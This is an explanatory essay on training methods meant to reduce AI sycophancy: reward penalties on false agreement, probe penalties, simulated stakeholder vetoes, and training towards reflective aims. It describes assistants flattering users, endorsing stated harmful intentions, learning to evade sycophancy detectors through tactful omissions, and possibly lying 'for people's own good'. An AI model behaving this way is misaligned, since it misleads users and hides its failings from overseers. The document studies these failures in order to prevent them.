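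Ordinary quality control is not a substitute for changing how ratings are collected and used. During Community Alignment's training phase, reviewers graded annotators' written reasons as high, medium or low quality, and a group could start the real work only when at least 85% of the sampled reasons were medium or better. This encourages people to explain themselves well, but Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed that people can write a fluent explanation for an answer they rejected.

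### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues leave the ratings alone and correct the reward that a model has learned from them. For a prompt x and an answer y,

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y)\,F(x)$$

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and F is 1 if the user's belief is false. The penalty λ therefore applies only to agreement with an error.

To choose its size, Shapira and colleagues require that training should not make agreement with the false belief more common than it was in the base model. Among all the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. There is exactly one, and this penalty produces it:

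$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here β is the strength of optimisation, m₁ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections.

In the simplest version of the coffee example, every agreeing answer scored 0.20 more than every correction. A penalty of 0.20 keeps the agreement rate at 30% at any strength of optimisation. The required penalty can also be smaller than the reward tilt. In another version, agreeing answers all scored 1, most corrections scored 0, and one correction in twenty scored 3, so the tilt was 0.85. The required penalty is about 0.53 at β = 0.75. At β = 2 it is zero, because optimisation already favours the corrections that scored 3.

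Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement steady on average. Agreement can still change a lot on individual prompts. For example, a base model might agree 30% of the time on each of two prompts, one with a tilt of 0.40 and the other with none. At β = 5, a common penalty of about 0.24 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first prompt and falls to 11% on the second. If the first kind of prompt concerns people's marriages and the second concerns trivia, the penalty fails to prevent the rise in agreement on the more important subject.

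A penalty designed only to stop face-saving from increasing would also leave in place any face-saving the assistant had already learned. The "base" model here is the assistant just before reinforcement learning, which may have learned face-saving from the example answers it was trained on, as the models Yang and colleagues tested did. A company could choose a larger penalty, but it could no longer use the theorem to work out how large.

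Shapira and colleagues did not train an assistant with their correction, but they cite an earlier experiment as evidence that the general approach can work. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward, scaled so that the penalty's typical variation was three quarters of the reward's.

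They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked the poem and sometimes that they really disliked it. The reward model chose the best of up to 32 comments. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the ordinary reward, and less with the penalty.

The researchers tested only selection among finished answers, for one kind of sycophancy, and left for later work the question of whether the method harmed other qualities. The method also penalised apparent sycophancy in every case, without checking whether the user was right. Papadatos and Freedman offer one answer, about staying true to one's values, as evidence that their probe had learned the right thing. The words "authenticity" and "integrity" received some of the least sycophantic scores in that answer, but a probe that reacted only to the vocabulary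 of honesty would score them the same way.

The main practical difficulty is detecting agreement. An answer can endorse the founder's plan implicitly, by praising his brand and explaining how to sell more cups. Shapira and colleagues warn that any usable detector will make mistakes about cases like this, and that a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. If the detector catches "you're right" but misses a tactful omission, training will favour the omission, and the assistant will sound less sycophantic while its sycophancy becomes harder to detect. The correction also requires reliably judging when the user is wrong, because penalising agreement with true beliefs would train the assistant to dispute them.

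### Consulting the other people involved

Conversations about personal matters often contain no fact to check, so a penalty on false agreement can't be applied. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that assistants flatter people in these conversations partly because training takes only the user into account. The paper's method replaces the human rater with a simulated group of people whom the advice would affect.

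In one example, a busy researcher asks whether he can let an AI write his conference reviews. A frozen copy of the model lists the people with an interest in the answer and keeps three: the papers' authors, the official overseeing the reviews, and the researcher's partner. The model being trained writes ten answers, some from those people's points of view so that at least a few disagree with the user. The frozen copy labels each answer as endorsing the user's conduct or pushing back, then simulates whether each person, including the user, would veto it. Training favours answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes.

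| Test | Ideal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice: gap from how often people endorse the user's action | 0% | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Stated intentions to cause harm: endorsed | 0% | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Conflicts where Reddit users blamed the writer: writer cleared | 0% | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One conflict told by each side: both sides cleared | 0% | 62.9% | 26.6% |

These are large improvements, and the training examples made by a model with 8 billion parameters also worked on one with 32 billion. On the Reddit conflicts, the trained model's verdicts were more accurate overall, but it more often blamed writers whom the forum had cleared. The method also takes a lot of computing, because it produces and judges so many answers. The simulated people may be stereotypes, since the model invents both their interests and their reactions.

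The first two rows count only answers that clearly endorsed or criticised the user. On general advice, only 28% of the trained 8-billion-parameter model's answers did either, so that result is weak evidence about the rest. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to prefer neutral answers. It took a clear position on only 0.6% of the harmful intentions, compared with 85.5% for the model trained with vetoes. When someone said he had cheated on his girlfriend, the neutral model replied that his feelings were valid and did not address the cheating. A company that only penalises endorsement could get the same evasive answers.

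The approach depends on someone else having a stake in the answer. The coffee founder's investors might veto false encouragement, but praising a weak poem harms nobody else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also built their training pairs without human ratings, so their success does not show whether or why raters prefer agreement.

### Training towards what people endorse on reflection

A more radical response is to stop treating raters' approval as the goal. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that, on reflection, people would want an assistant to be "accurate rather than flattering", even though they reward something else in the moment. They propose training for competence, meaning success at the user's actual problem, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, companies could still adapt an assistant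 to local customs and real differences in values.

Under this proposal, a company would judge advice about the coffee plan by whether the business became viable, using measures chosen in advance, and would not count the founder's satisfaction. But Kazeev and Phan warn that an assistant trained only for results might learn to deceive people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. They therefore require every acceptable answer to be honest. If honesty were just another term in the reward, the benefit of a useful enough lie could outweigh it, just as a very warm answer could outweigh a penalty of 0.20 for agreeing with a mistake. The assistant could still choose what to emphasise and the order in which to break bad news.

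Kazeev and Phan offer an argument but no training experiment. Results can take years to arrive, and a business can fail despite good advice. Their premise that people reward agreement more consistently than correction is also too broad, since the Community Alignment annotators showed little preference for agreement.

Whoever writes the limits may have the same gap between stated and enacted values as a rater. Bai and colleagues' *Constitutional AI* suggests how this might happen. In it, an AI model compares answers using written principles, one of which favours whatever a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Kazeev and Phan consider two objections, that their limits lack democratic legitimacy and that they reflect one culture's values. They reply that accuracy can be tested against the world, and honesty against a model's internal probabilities, whereas a preference can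 be tested only against more preferences. They also point out that ordinary preference training has values built into it too, but nobody can read them. They would have companies publish each version of the limits with reasons, so that researchers, regulators and the people affected could challenge it.

Publishing a company's rules is a good way to deal with badly written ones, but it helps less when the company doesn't follow a sound rule, as happened with OpenAI's rule against sycophancy and its GPT-4o update. Kazeev and Phan accept that how strictly a company enforces honesty will depend on what customers tolerate, since people will abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch. Outsiders would therefore need to see how the company tests its assistants and what it does when the results of honesty tests and user trials conflict.
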